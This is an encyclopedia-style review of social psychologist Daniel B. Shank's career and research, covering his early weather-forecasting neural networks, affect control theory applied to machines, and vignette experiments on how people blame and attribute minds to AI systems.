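# Daniel B. Shank: career and research on how people perceive artificial intelligence

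## Education, posts and collaborators

Daniel B. Shank is a social psychologist who studies how people perceive artificial intelligence (AI). He is an associate professor of psychological science at Missouri University of Science and Technology (Missouri S&T), a research university in Rolla that focuses on science and engineering. According to his Missouri S&T profile, he investigates how people judge the actions, recommendations and creations of AI systems compared with those of humans. These judgments include how moral an act seems, how people feel about the human or AI that did it, and how much of a mind they think that actor has.

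These are questions about what people believe. If people blame a chatbot for bad advice, Shank can measure how much they blame it and investigate why, but his methods cannot settle whether the chatbot deserves the blame or has a mind.

### Computing first, then sociology

According to his curriculum vitae of July 2026, Shank earned a bachelor's degree in computer science from Harding University in 2003. He then earned a master's in artificial intelligence in 2006, a master's in sociology in 2008 and a doctorate in sociology in 2012, all from the University of Georgia. He studied computing before sociology, and his earliest research had no human participants.

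That research was about predicting the dew point, the temperature at which water vapour in the air condenses. Farmers can use it to anticipate frost, and a high dew point makes a heat wave more dangerous. Other researchers had estimated it from other weather readings, mostly to fill gaps in old records, but few had tried to predict it hours ahead. Shank (2006) did so in his first master's thesis, *Dew Point Temperature Prediction Using Artificial Neural Networks*, supervised by Ron McClendon. An artificial neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of many numerical connections. Shank trained his networks on records from Georgia's automated weather stations, with a separate network for each forecast from one to twelve hours ahead.

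He developed the networks on 2002–2004 data from 20 stations, then tested them on 2005 data from 20 other stations to check that they had not merely memorised patterns specific to one place or year. The useful inputs were recent values of the dew point itself, humidity, sunlight, air temperature, wind speed and vapour pressure. Because a plain 24-hour number puts 11 p.m. and midnight at opposite ends of the scale, Shank gave each hour a degree of membership in four overlapping categories, so that 9 a.m. counted as half "morning" and half "noon". On the unseen data, the forecasts were off by an average of 0.55 °C one hour ahead and 2.28 °C twelve hours ahead.

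In a follow-up paper, *Ensemble Artificial Neural Networks for Prediction of Dew Point Temperature* (2008), Shank, McClendon and colleagues combined several networks and cut the error in twelve-hour predictions by a further 0.135 °C, a small gain. They built the system for Georgia's public weather website.

Shank had changed subject by the time that paper appeared. He was giving talks on people's feelings toward computers by 2007, and his 2008 master's thesis in sociology was titled "Affect toward Computers Who Coerce in Social Exchange". In sociology, social exchange means dealings in which each side gives something in the hope of getting something back. His supervisor was Dawn Robinson, who works on formal theories of identity and emotion and tests them largely by experiment, according to her University of Georgia profile. She introduced him to affect control theory, a mathematical theory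 in sociology that people act and interpret events so as to keep their culturally shared feelings about identities and actions intact. The two wrote an encyclopedia entry on it in 2010.

Robinson also supervised Shank's doctorate, either alone or jointly. Her curriculum vitae, on the University of Georgia website, lists his dissertation among those she "directed and co-directed".

Shank's dissertation, *Agency and Emotion in Interactions with Technological Representatives of Organizations* (2012), examined where customers direct their feelings when a company replaces its human representatives with computers. He expected them to direct their anger or gratitude at the company, because a computer seems to have less agency, or power to act on its own account, than a person. In a laboratory experiment, 231 participants had what appeared to be real business dealings over the internet. Shank varied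 whether the representative was a human or a computer, how it behaved, and how tightly the company constrained it.

The results partly supported the prediction. The more agency customers saw in a representative, the more they directed their emotions and future business at the representative rather than the company. But customers also directed feelings at computer representatives, even though they often saw them as having less agency. In effect, less of the customers' resentment reached the company after a bad encounter, and less of their goodwill reached it after a good one.

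In Shank's first large experiment, being a computer and having less of a mind had opposite effects on people's reactions. When reading his later work, one therefore can't assume that the lack of a mind explains every difference between reactions to machines and reactions to people.

### Birmingham, Melbourne and Rolla

After his doctorate, Shank spent a year (2012–13) as a research fellow in sociology at the University of Alabama at Birmingham. He worked there with the sociologist Shelia Cotten, who brought him into research on young people's use of technology. In 2013 he moved to the University of Melbourne as a research fellow in psychology, and he has worked in psychology departments ever since.

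In *Technology and Emotions*, a handbook chapter from his Melbourne years, Shank (2014) still took what he called a sociological perspective. The chapter covered the emotions people feel when using technology, those that pass between people through it, and those people feel when they interact directly with computer agents and robots. The last of these became his main subject.

At Melbourne, Shank also did research that had little to do with machines, studying cooperation and climate change with Yoshihisa Kashima, a social psychologist who studies how culture spreads and persists. In their best-known joint paper, *Norm Talk and Human Cooperation* (2019), they used group games in which players decide how much to put into a common pot, and found that talk about what people ought to do helped sustain cooperation.

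Missouri S&T hired Shank in 2016, and he became an associate professor in 2022 and assistant chair of his department in 2024. At the engineering-focused university, he has worked with colleagues who build or study particular technologies. He and David Wright worked together on smart homes, then joined Sarah Hercula and Jessica Cundiff in a recent study of how users react to the accents of voice assistants such as Siri. His main collaborator on medical AI is Casey Canfield, an engineer who studies how people make decisions with the help of software.

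Shank kept his ties to sociology. In 2019 he and Robinson published a paper on whether customers hold a company or its representative responsible, and helped to organise the annual conference on group processes, the branch of sociology from which much of this experimental tradition comes. He has also worked with Jenny Davis, a sociologist of technology, on how people take the perspective of an AI. More recently he has written with researchers at the Sentience Institute, a non-profit that studies how far people extend moral concern to animals and possible digital minds. That group was interested in what people think humans might owe to AI systems, whereas Shank had mostly studied what people hold against those systems.

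Students coauthored 41 of the 63 papers on Shank's 2026 curriculum vitae. One of them, Alyssa DeSanti, wrote with Shank in 2018 about moral violations by AI systems, and he now chairs her doctoral committee. Harishankar Subramanian, a doctoral student in engineering management, led two of the papers with Canfield on how an AI system should present its advice.

Campus news from Missouri S&T also links Shank to faculty awards and two rounds of internal seed funding in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 the university counted him among 88 of its researchers in the top 2% of cited scientists in their fields.

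### The kidney grant

Shank shares the largest grant on his record with a team led by Canfield. The National Science Foundation awarded the team $1.8 million in 2022 to build and test an AI aid for placing donated kidneys, after a $150,000 planning grant in 2020. Missouri S&T (2022) reported that close to 100,000 people in the United States were waiting for a kidney, while up to a fifth of donated kidneys went to waste. Delay is a large part of the problem. A patient near the top of the list can often refuse an imperfect kidney because a better one will probably come soon, but each refusal makes the organ harder to place.

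The team includes engineers, computer scientists, philosophers and transplant clinicians. Its partners are Saint Louis University, the United Network for Organ Sharing (which works on matching organs to patients) and Mid-America Transplant (which recovers organs from donors in the region). The questions on the project's Missouri S&T page include how to measure the preferences of the system's future users, and how to make its output fair when they disagree about fairness.

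On this team, Shank studies the people who have to decide whether to rely on the models his colleagues build. Missouri S&T's *WTC 2025* lists five abstracts that the team had accepted for a transplant conference in August 2025. Four deal with predictive models and their possible biases, and Shank is not a coauthor of any of them. He is a coauthor of the fifth, on disagreements within organ procurement organisations about whether and how to adopt AI. Twenty years earlier, he had built the forecasting model for a decision aid himself.

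The main trial has run late. It uses SimUNet, a simulation in which transplant professionals respond to realistic kidney offers. The team first aimed to start in September 2025 and later spoke of a field trial in 2026. On 15 July 2026, the American Society of Transplant Surgeons was inviting people who evaluate kidney offers to register (*Participate in Study*, 2026). The four-year grant began on 1 October 2022, and Shank's curriculum vitae lists it to September 2026, so the trial was still recruiting with under three months left. An extension would be unsurprising, but neither the university nor the foundation appears to have announced one.

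### Mind perception and the vignette experiment

A smaller grant was more closely related to Shank's main research. The Army Research Office, which funds basic science for the US Army, supported his research on mind perception and the morality of AI with $229,681 from 2019 to 2023.

Mind perception means attributing mental capacities to a being or a machine. People do this all the time with infants and dogs, and sometimes with robot vacuum cleaners. Psychologists often divide these capacities into agency (planning, acting) and experience (feeling, sensing), because people do not always attribute both to the same thing. For example, someone may believe that a chess program can plan but not feel, and believe roughly the opposite of a newborn baby. To measure mind perception, researchers typically ask people to rate how capable something is of planning, remembering, feeling pain and so on, then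 average the ratings for each group of capacities.

The link to morality is intuitive because people may blame a being that seems able to plan when things go wrong, and may think it possible to wrong a being that seems able to suffer. If they see a little agency in an AI system and hardly any experience, they might hold it partly responsible for harm while feeling no obligation toward it.

To test ideas of this kind, Shank often uses vignette experiments, in which people read and rate short descriptions of events that differ in one feature. For example, a story might say that a bank turned down a loan applicant because of the neighbourhood she lives in. Half the participants read that a loan officer made the decision, and the other half read that an AI program did, with every other word the same. Because chance determines who reads which version, the two groups should be alike on average,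 and a reliable difference in their ratings must come from whether the decision-maker was a human or an AI. If the first group rated the decision 6 out of 7 for wrongness and the second rated it 5 (the numbers are invented), the change of decision-maker would account for the one-point difference.

Wrongness and blame need separate questions, because wrongness is how bad the act was and blame is how much a given actor is at fault. A reader can find the loan decision equally bad in both versions but blame the program less than the officer, perhaps because some of the blame shifts to the bank or the programmers.

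Finding out why the ratings differ is harder. A researcher can ask participants how much of a mind they saw in the decision-maker and check whether those who saw more also blamed more. But the blame may come first, since someone who is already angry at the program may then credit it with intentions. A better test also varies the mind in the story, for example by describing one program that weighs each case and another that applies a fixed rule. Shank's dissertation used the same logic. He varied the company's control over its representative independently of whether the representative was human, so he could separate the two effects.

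The method has obvious weaknesses. Participants in a vignette study don't actually lose a loan, and giving a rating on a seven-point scale is very different from filing a complaint or a lawsuit. The word "AI" is also vague, so one reader may imagine a spreadsheet while another imagines a robot. What people imagine has changed over the years in which Shank has been running these experiments. Most participants in 2018 had never held a conversation with a capable chatbot, so their ratings may not match what people would say about the same story now.

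## Affect control theory and how people feel about machines

Before Shank studied how people blame machines, he studied how people feel about them, using affect control theory, which he had learned from Robinson at Georgia. The sociologist David Heise developed the theory in the 1970s to explain how people deal with other people, and he worked on it until his death in 2021. Much of Shank's research is about how far the theory still works when one side of the interaction is a machine.

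### How the theory works

Heise started from the idea that words for people and actions carry feelings that members of a culture largely share. Most people feel that a nurse is good and a thief is bad before they know anything about a particular nurse or thief. Researchers measure these feelings on three scales: evaluation (good or bad), potency (powerful or weak) and activity (lively or quiet). Each scale runs from −4 to +4, where 1 means "slightly", 2 "quite", 3 "extremely" and 4 "infinitely". They average many people's ratings to give each word a profile of three numbers. Kroska, Powell and colleagues (2023) report in *Affect Control Theories* that researchers have collected such profiles for thousands of words in several cultures.

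The theory describes social life as a series of events, each with an actor, a behaviour and an object (the target of the behaviour), such as "The receptionist insults the visitor." The theory's equations use the stable ratings of all three elements to predict the momentary impression that the event leaves of each. Researchers estimated the equations from people's ratings of many events, so the equations reflect the habits of a particular culture. Kroska and colleagues describe work by Jun Zhao, who found that treating a low-status person nicely can damage the actor's image in the United States but improve it in China.

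Deflection is the gap between the stable ratings and the momentary ones. To calculate it, researchers take the difference on each scale, square it and add up the squares. Suppose that people give receptionists a stable rating of (1.5, 1.0, 0.5) for evaluation, potency and activity, and that the insult leaves this receptionist at (−0.5, 0.8, 0.6). These numbers are invented. The receptionist's share of the deflection is then:

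(1.5 − (−0.5))² + (1.0 − 0.8)² + (0.5 − 0.6)² = 4.00 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 4.05

Nearly all of it comes from evaluation, because squaring makes one large gap count for much more than several small ones. The behaviour and the visitor also add to the event's total.

Heise's central claim is that people try to keep deflection low. An observer who sees the insult should find it odd and expect the receptionist to make up for it, perhaps by apologising. If no apology comes, the observer can reinterpret the event by deciding that the receptionist was only teasing, is exhausted, or is really a bully. Each new label has its own ratings, and the observer should favour one that makes the event less surprising. The theory also predicts emotions. A receptionist who seems worse than receptionists are supposed to be should feel bad.

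If people gave a booking program the same three stable ratings as the human receptionist, the equations would predict the same impression after the same insult. Researchers have to test whether people actually react that way.

### Putting a machine in the actor's place

In *An Affect Control Theory of Technology*, Shank (2010) set out three conditions a machine must meet to count as an actor in affect control theory: people must see its behaviour as social, have shared labels for it, and largely agree in their feelings about those labels. For the first condition, Shank relied on earlier experiments in which people responded socially to computers that gave only small cues, such as speaking or filling a social role. He thought the second was easy to meet because many devices have their names printed on them.

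He tested the third with a survey at the University of Georgia in 2008, using answers from 174 people who each rated 40 of 80 technology-related terms. They agreed on evaluation about as much as people in an earlier survey had agreed about human identities, but they agreed less on potency and activity. Men's potency ratings, for example, had a typical standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.78, against 1.24 in the earlier survey. Shank concluded that people's feelings about technology were shared to a comparable degree, which seems fair for evaluation but slightly overstated for the other two scales.

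In the survey, regular users of a technology usually rated it higher than other people did. Facebook's regular users gave it 2.63 for evaluation, while the seven participants who didn't use it regularly gave it −1.43. Shank could not tell whether using a technology made people like it or liking it made people use it. Ageing technologies got low ratings, and cassette players and VCRs scored far below their replacements on all three scales.

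Such a profile lets researchers compare a robot and a receptionist on the same scales. But it describes one group of people at one time, and feelings about machines may change faster than feelings about nurses. "Robot" scored about 1.3 for evaluation in the 2008 survey and 0.69 in ratings that Shank published in 2025. The drop may partly reflect a difference in participants, since the later ratings came from adults recruited online.

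Shank also brought technology into the theory by studying, with the design researcher Rohan Lulham, how possessions change the impression their owner makes. For instance, people's feelings about Mustangs can affect how they feel about a salesclerk who drives one, much as an adjective describing the clerk would.

The 2010 paper left open whether the equations, which researchers had built from human interactions, would also predict impressions of machines. It also left open whether people try to maintain their feelings about machines, as they do with people according to the theory.

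### Coercive computers and online representatives

Shank's early experiments compared reactions to humans and computers that did the same thing. For *Perceived Justice and Reactions to Coercive Computers* (2012), he repeated a laboratory study in which the sociologist Linda Molm and her colleagues had examined coercion, and added a condition in which the exchange partner was a computer. Coercion here means imposing losses on someone to get benefits from them. The 121 participants saw coercion by a computer as less unjust than the same coercion by a human, and they resisted and retaliated less.

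A conference paper with the same title as Shank's master's thesis, *Affect toward Computers Who Coerce in Social Exchange* (2008), reported how participants in an experiment modelled on Molm's work felt about their partners. Participants formed similar impressions of humans and computers overall, but thought better of a coercive computer than of a coercive human.

The 2012 experiment is unusual in this line of research because it studied participants' behaviour, namely resistance and retaliation. The sociologist Lynn Smith-Lovin, a leading figure in the theory's development, had called for tests that used both verbal accounts and behaviour, in an assessment reissued in *Affect control theory* (2016). Most of Shank's later work on affective impressions uses ratings alone.

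In the next experiment, *Impressions of Computer and Human Agents After Interaction* (2014), Shank used much the same set-up as in his dissertation, with customers who dealt online with a human or computer representative under tighter or looser constraints. He also varied product quality. He expected product quality to affect how good the representative seemed and constraint to affect how powerful it seemed, with both effects weaker for a computer.

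Shank was right about power. According to a summary in Shank, Burns and colleagues (2020), *Software Program, Bot, or Artificial Intelligence?*, computers that were free to act seemed less powerful than free humans, but constrained computers seemed less weak than constrained humans. With invented numbers, constraint might lower a human's potency rating from 2 to −1 and a computer's only from 1 to 0. So it would be misleading to say simply that people in this experiment saw computers as weaker.

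The experiment did not support the prediction about goodness, that product quality would matter less to impressions of a computer. This is slightly at odds with the 2008 result, in which bad behaviour reduced the perceived goodness of computers less than that of humans. Selling a poor product may differ from coercion because a customer can blame the company for the product.

### Better humans, stronger machines

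When Shank turned to AI, he had to account for the many words people use for the same system. In 2020 he and his students compared 25 general labels for technology, using ratings from 59 online participants. "Bot" was the only label with a negative average for evaluation (−0.38), and "laptop" had the highest (2.11). Labels for autonomous or intelligent technologies, which were less familiar to participants, averaged 0.96, against 1.60 for more traditional ones. Potency depended more on whether the technology was physical, with physical technologies averaging 1.39 and digital ones 0.63. A study that calls a program a "bot" may therefore get a colder reaction than one that calls the same program an "app".

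For *Humans Are Perceived as Better, But Weaker, Than Artificial Intelligence*, Shank, Bowen and colleagues (2021) wrote human, computer and AI versions of 59 roles, such as a product-assembling employee, computer system and artificial intelligence. The 549 participants rated both humans and computer systems as better than AIs, and humans as weaker and less active than either kind of machine. Describing the worker as part of a team did not change ratings of goodness or power, but it made humans seem more active, so that they were no longer rated less active than the machines.

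This looks like a reversal of the 2014 result on power, at least for representatives who were free to act. The word "AI" cannot explain it, because ordinary computer systems also scored higher on power than humans in 2021. A growing respect for computers is also an unlikely explanation, because in the 2008 survey men had already given "computer" 2.36 for potency and "human" 1.08, and women had given them 2.40 and 1.61.

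A better explanation is that the experiments measured different things. Participants in 2014 rated one representative after dealing with it, while those in 2021 rated descriptions of roles with no event attached. In the theory's terms, the first rating is an impression and the second is closer to a stable feeling. People may think of computers in general as powerful and still find that a particular one has little authority when they try to buy something from it. Constraint may also matter, since the word "employee" suggests someone who takes orders, and in 2014 constrained humans seemed weaker than constrained computers. Both explanations fit the results, but neither paper tested them. Testing them would require ratings before and after the same interaction, with humans and machines under the same constraints.

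Shank, Dew and Sajjad (2024) added a moral choice in *Moral Behaviour Alters Impressions of Humans and Ais on Teams*. In four studies about chess, esports and writing poetry, participants read about a team of two humans and two AIs. One member, a human in some versions and an AI in others, had a chance to cheat and either took it or did not. Behaving ethically raised participants' impressions of the human's goodness more than the AI's, while cheating raised their impressions of the AI's power more than the human's. Impressions of the team as a whole did not differ systematically according to whether a human or an AI had acted.

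The 2014 and 2024 results do not fit a simple rule that people react less strongly to machines. In 2014, being a computer weakened the effect on power and had no clear effect on goodness. In 2024, being an AI strengthened one effect on power and weakened one on goodness. The source of the power may explain the difference. In the earlier experiment, it came from the freedom an organisation allowed its representative. A cheating AI seems to break the rules on its own, which people may find more striking in a machine than in a person. This explanation is a guess, and the ratings do not measure whom people blamed.

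### Testing the equations on machines

In *Predicting Affective Impressions in Human-Computer Interaction* (2025), Shank, Hammond and Sajjad tested the first question left open in 2010. They collected stable ratings of well-known technologies and paired each one with the human identity whose ratings were closest. A robot was paired with a mayor, a home security system with a mother and a spam bot with a womaniser. Because the ratings within each pair were nearly the same, the equations predicted nearly the same impressions for both.

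In the first study, 405 participants read sentences in which one of 55 technologies or its human counterpart helped, failed, pleased or disappointed a person, then rated the actor. Two more studies used eight conversational technologies, such as Siri, and eight that move physically, such as drones. In these, the technology was sometimes the actor and sometimes the object, so a chatbot might misunderstand a person or be misunderstood by one. The researchers counted a prediction as accurate if it came within one point of the average rating.

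| What participants rated | Evaluation | Potency | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans as actors | 86.4% | 60.9% | 87.3% |
| Technologies as actors | 66.4% | 55.9% | 77.2% |
| Conversational technologies as actors | 67.5% | 67.5% | 66.7% |
| Conversational technologies as objects | 64.2% | 95.0% | 56.7% |
| Physically moving technologies as actors | 81.3% | 88.5% | 72.9% |
| Physically moving technologies as objects | 58.3% | 71.9% | 52.1% |

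The top two rows give the only direct comparison with humans. The equations were less accurate for technologies than for humans on evaluation and activity, and the difference on potency was too small to be statistically reliable. So people do not react to a robot exactly as they would to a person with the same profile, and the clearest difference is in how good or bad the actor seems after the event.

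The accuracy percentages depend heavily on the cutoff, which Shank and colleagues acknowledge is arbitrary. In the first study, accuracy rose above 90% for technologies and 95% for humans with a two-point margin, but fell to about 35% and 45% with a half-point margin. The paper also has no simple benchmark, such as predicting that the event changes nothing. This matters most for the 95% figure, because Shank and colleagues suggest that a remark directed at a technology may barely change how powerful it seems. If so, even a prediction of no change would do well.

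The first study's sample was also young, with an average age of 27, and mostly female. The list of technologies left out ChatGPT and similar chatbots. The researchers expected the theory to predict reactions to these chatbots better, because they seem more humanlike, but had no data on this. They also left the second question from 2010 for future work. Participants had no chance to apologise to a chatbot, stop using it or decide it was a different sort of thing, so the ratings cannot show whether people act to restore their feelings about machines.

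### Impressions formed by language models

In a 2025 conference paper, *Impact of LLM Alignment on Impression Formation in Social Interactions*, Shank studied the impressions that AI systems form of people, rather than those people form of AI. Ala Tak, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, led the work with Shank, Anahita Bolourani and Jonathan Gratch. They asked whether language models combine actor, behaviour and object as affect control theory does, and how alignment training affects the result. Developers use this further training to make a model behave as people want, for example by rewarding answers that human raters prefer.

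The team created nearly 26,000 artificial events and compared the models' impressions of them with the theory's predictions. The models included GPT-4 and several versions of Meta's LLaMA-3 with different kinds of further training. In the theory, a professor who praises a student leaves a very different impression from one who humiliates a student. In most of the models, the impression depended overwhelmingly on who the actor was, and little on what the actor did or to whom.

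Alignment training did not reliably fix this. Tak (2025) reports in *How Language Models Form Social Impressions (and what that reveals)* that some models became more extreme after the training, others moved further from the theory's predictions, and the shifts were hard to anticipate. Tak worries that a model used in hiring or health care could misread people by giving too much weight to their social labels.

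The study compared the models with the theory's equations, which are an imperfect guide to human judgment. In Shank's test, the equations' predictions of people's potency ratings for human actors were off by more than a point almost 40% of the time. Errors in the equations could therefore explain some disagreements over single events, but it is hard to see how they would explain a pattern in which the actor's behaviour hardly matters. A bigger limitation is that developers have since replaced GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 with much more capable systems, and the results may not apply to those.

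## Studies of AI wrongdoing, blame and perceived mind

People can think well or badly of a machine without holding it responsible for anything. Shank studied blame in a separate series of experiments, beginning with AI systems that had been in the news for wrongdoing.

### Events from the news

In *Attributions of Morality and Mind to Artificial Intelligence after Real-World Moral Violations*, Shank and DeSanti (2018) asked participants about seven real events involving AI. In one, the media portrayed the AI judge of a beauty contest as racist because it chose mostly light-skinned winners. The study varied whether the event ended in a moral violation and whether the description explained the AI's algorithm. Participants were more likely to report a violation when the event ended in one, and also when the algorithm was explained. Yet only 43.5% of those who read about a violation were sure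 that one had occurred.

Participants attributed more wrongness to the AI when the story included a violation, but not to the organisation, the programmer or the users. They may still have faulted the company, but equally in both versions of the story. They also thought the AI was moderately aware of what it was doing and moderately responsible for it.

AIs and humans often share decisions. In *When Are Artificial Intelligence vs. Human Agents Faulted for Wrongdoing?*, Shank, DeSanti and Maninger (2019) used four real cases in which an AI had produced a violation. They rewrote the cases so that the decision came from an AI alone, a human alone, a human monitoring an AI, or a human who received an AI's recommendation.

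The arrangement made little difference to how much participants faulted the AI, but they faulted a human monitor less than a human who decided alone or received a recommendation. This may be because a monitor only fails to stop a bad decision, whereas someone who receives a recommendation still makes the decision. In both joint arrangements, participants faulted the AI less than the human.

Shank and colleagues warn that people could use AIs as scapegoats for human failings. But participants blamed the AI about equally in every arrangement, so the blame that the monitor escaped did not seem to shift to the AI, and total blame may have fallen.

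### Wrongs from everyday life

Events that make the news are unusually striking, so Shank also asked people about their own encounters with AI. One self-report study in 2019 examined the emotions people feel when they perceive a mind in an AI. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) mention in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* that these emotions can include both happiness and unease.

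For "Exposed by AIs!" (2020), Shank and Gott asked participants to choose one of six kinds of moral violation and describe a time when an AI had committed it. Maninger and Shank (2022) report in *Perceptions of Violations by Artificial and Human Actors across Moral Foundations* that participants chose each of the six at least some of the time. Typical problems included smart home devices that laughed unprompted and scared children, and recommendation systems that exposed children to violent or sexual material. Because the researchers asked for examples, these accounts cannot show how often such problems occur.

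In *How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence Versus Humans*, Wilson, Stefanik and Shank (2022) turned such encounters into short scenarios and wrote nearly identical versions in which a human did the same thing. Participants judged the humans' behaviour more wrong and more intentional than the AI's, and blamed the humans more.

A second study replicated these results. Wilson and her coauthors also showed some of its participants the contrasting scenario, so that someone rating the AI could see the human version too. This might have led people to correct any double standard they were applying without noticing, but it made no significant difference.

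Participants' written explanations suggest why. They often described the AI as programmed and therefore unable to intend what happened. They saw humans as able to intend their actions, and either held them fully responsible or excused them for making a mistake.

### Six kinds of wrong

The six kinds of violation come from moral foundations theory, which explains moral judgments across cultures in terms of a few basic concerns. Maninger and Shank used it to ask whether the difference in how people judge humans and machines depends on the kind of violation. They adapted 18 scenarios, three for each foundation, from ones about humans that other researchers had already tested, replacing the humans with machines.

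In the first study, 135 people rated the machine scenarios, and Maninger and Shank compared the results with older ratings of the human scenarios. For the second study, they rewrote the machine scenarios with human actors to get closer matches, then gave 281 people either the human or the machine versions. The last two columns of the table show how often participants in the second study recognised the expected kind of violation.

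| Foundation | What violates it | Example with a machine | Human actor | Machine actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Harm: hurting others or failing to look after them | A dog-training robot jabs a dog to make it do tricks | 69.0% | 64.7% |
| Fairness | Unfairness: cheating or discriminating | A robot referee makes bad calls that help its favoured team | 76.6% | 71.4% |
| Loyalty | Betrayal: turning against one's own group | A robotic mascot boos its school's team | 49.0% | 44.1% |
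| Authority | Subversion: disregarding one's place in a hierarchy | A robot turns its back while its user questions its work | 56.4% | 20.7% |
| Sanctity | Degradation: doing something disgusting or impure | A robot in a morgue leaves a spare battery charging on a dead body | 50.3% | 42.6% |
| Liberty | Oppression: dominating or bullying others | An automated personnel system bans bright colours at work | 52.7% | 34.4% |

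Only the differences for authority and liberty were statistically reliable.

Participants rated the acts almost equally wrong (an average of 3.56 out of 5 for humans and 3.41 for machines), but they blamed the humans much more (3.88 versus 2.34). The gap in blame was about ten times the gap in wrongness, so measuring only wrongness would have missed most of the difference.

Maninger and Shank explained the gap with a theory of blame by the psychologist Bertram Malle and his colleagues. According to the theory, observers first ask whether the actor acted intentionally. If so, they consider the actor's reasons; if not, they ask whether the actor had a duty to prevent the outcome and was able to. Participants considered 81.7% of the human acts intentional, but only 44.2% of the machine acts. They also thought the machines much less able to change what happened. After Maninger and Shank adjusted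 for these judgments and for wrongness, participants blamed machines only slightly less than humans.

They concluded that direct harm is an exception, and that people blame a machine for it much as they would blame a human. This conclusion is too strong, because they found no reliable difference for harm after adjusting for intention and ability, which people tend to think machines lack. People would still blame an actual machine less for hurting someone because it would seem unable to intend the harm.

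A plausible explanation for the subversion result is the kind of duty involved. Jabbing a dog hurts it no matter who does it, but turning away from a boss is wrong because employees owe their boss some respect as part of the job. A robot has an owner or a user, but it hasn't accepted a job and has no standing among colleagues to lose. When it turns away, people may see a fault in the machine rather than an insult. In the second study, 39.1% of participants saw nothing wrong in the machines' subversive acts, compared with 18.1% for the humans' acts.

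This explanation has two problems. First, loyalty also depends on belonging to a group, yet participants recognised betrayal by machines almost as often as betrayal by humans. Second, the wording of the scenarios may matter. Maninger and Shank dropped one of the three authority scenarios because people saw no violation in its human version. In the other two, the human defied a boss and the machine defied a user, so participants were judging a different relationship as well as a different actor. A better test would put a robot under the same supervisor as the human.

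### When people judge machines more harshly

Hidalgo and colleagues report in *How Humans Judge Machines* that people judged humans more harshly than machines over unfairness, mostly because they attributed more intention to the humans, but judged machines more harshly in scenarios involving physical harm. Maninger and Shank, by contrast, found that participants considered harm worse when a human caused it, and considered unfairness equally wrong whether a human or a machine was responsible.

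The scenarios probably explain much of this. Two of Maninger and Shank's three harm scenarios were insults about a woman's appearance, such as a weight-loss kiosk telling her how fat she looked in her jeans. Unlike an injury, an insult hurts much less if the speaker can't mean it. *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, a Scientific American article on Hidalgo's findings, makes the similar point that people judge machines more by the consequences of what they do, rather than simply favouring humans.

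Unfairness also covers very different acts. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues reported eight studies of gender discrimination in hiring. They found that people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, a difference Maninger and Shank did not find. Discrimination seems worse when it comes from prejudice, which people hesitate to attribute to a program. Maninger and Shank's scenarios were about bribery, conflicts of interest and biased refereeing, which may seem wrong simply because the result is unfair.

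Shank's finding that people blame machines less holds for the kinds of wrongdoing he tested, but it may not apply to a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian.

### Does perceiving a mind increase blame?

Participants in the 2018 study who saw more of a mind in the AI also attributed more intention and wrongness to it. But Shank and DeSanti did not directly vary how much of a mind participants saw, and explaining the AI's algorithm raised perceived mind only marginally, so participants' moral judgments may have led them to see more of a mind in the AI.

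Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, tested the link between perceived mind and blame by experiment. In one study, 163 people read about an AI that did something wrong, such as putting high-status staff first in the queue for COVID-19 vaccines. Some read about a plain program, and others read about "Tay", which was given irrelevant personal details such as being tall and 30 years old, owning a dog and loving *Star Wars*. The second group saw more of a mind in the AI and blamed it more.

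Joo also asked whether people would blame the company less when they blamed the AI more. In two of the three studies, participants had to divide 100% of the responsibility among the AI, the company and others. When they saw more of a mind in the AI, they gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one. But in the vaccine study, where participants rated each party separately, they did not blame the company significantly less.

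The evidence that blame shifts away from companies is weak. When shares of blame must add up to 100%, giving more to one party means giving less to another. The shift appeared in only one experiment, which had 101 participants, and the results barely reached significance on a lenient one-sided test. Participants in that experiment still held the company more responsible than the AI.

It is also unclear whether perceived agency or perceived experience matters more in how people judge AI. In *Can Mind Perception Explain Virtuous Character Judgments of Artificial Intelligence?* (Shank, North and colleagues, 2021), participants read about humans and AIs that behaved well or badly in matters such as truth, justice and fear. They drew weaker conclusions about the AIs' character than about the humans', and perceived experience explained more of the difference than perceived agency did. But in *Why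 people judge humans differently from machines* (Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo, 2022), increasing a machine's perceived agency made people judge it more like a human, while increasing its perceived experience did not.

These results may be compatible, because judging character differs from judging an act. It is hard to call a machine brave if it cannot feel fear, but to blame it for a decision, people may only need to believe it could have chosen differently.

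Knowing how a machine works does not always stop people from blaming it. In *Warrior Bot, Relational Bot, Blameworthy Bot*, Shank, Sunkpal and colleagues (2026) followed a student team as it designed, built, tested and competed with a combat robot. The students presented the robot to outsiders as a warrior, but among themselves they treated it like a child, a pet or a set of parts. When something went wrong, they blamed the robot, its parts or other people, depending on whether they thought the robot was performing as designed. The study covered only one team, but its members were responding to the failures of a real machine.

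### Describing a machine as autonomous or sentient

Perceiving a mind may also affect how people want to treat a machine and how much they fear it. Pauketat and colleagues studied both in four experiments with 2,702 people. Participants read about Corion, an invented office assistant. In some versions, Corion was autonomous, or self-governing. When a cool breeze entered the room, it turned itself on and decided to read about wind instead of doing calculations. In others, it was sentient, or able to sense and feel, and the breeze gave it intense pleasure. The first experiment varied autonomy, the second varied sentience, and the last two used every combination of both.

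All participants then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime. They rated Corion's mind and answered questions about AI in general, including whether robots and AIs deserve respect.

Describing Corion as sentient raised perceived mind much more than describing it as autonomous did. In the largest experiment, with 1,451 people, the effect size was 0.49 for sentience and 0.11 for autonomy, on a measure that runs from 0 to 1. Some of this gap was almost inevitable, because participants rated whether Corion had feelings, and those who read the sentient version had been told that it did.

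Pauketat and colleagues also report that sentience raised moral concern more than autonomy did, but this advantage was small and uneven. Autonomy had the larger effect in the first two experiments, which tested the two descriptions separately. Sentience had a larger effect in the third, and the two effects were nearly equal in the fourth.

Autonomy raised the perceived harmfulness of AI in all three experiments that varied it, whereas sentience did so in only one. Autonomy did not affect support for banning advanced AI, while sentience increased it in the second experiment, reduced it in the third and had no effect in the fourth. The third experiment took place after the release of ChatGPT, and Pauketat and colleagues suggest that the change in news coverage may have contributed to the reversal.

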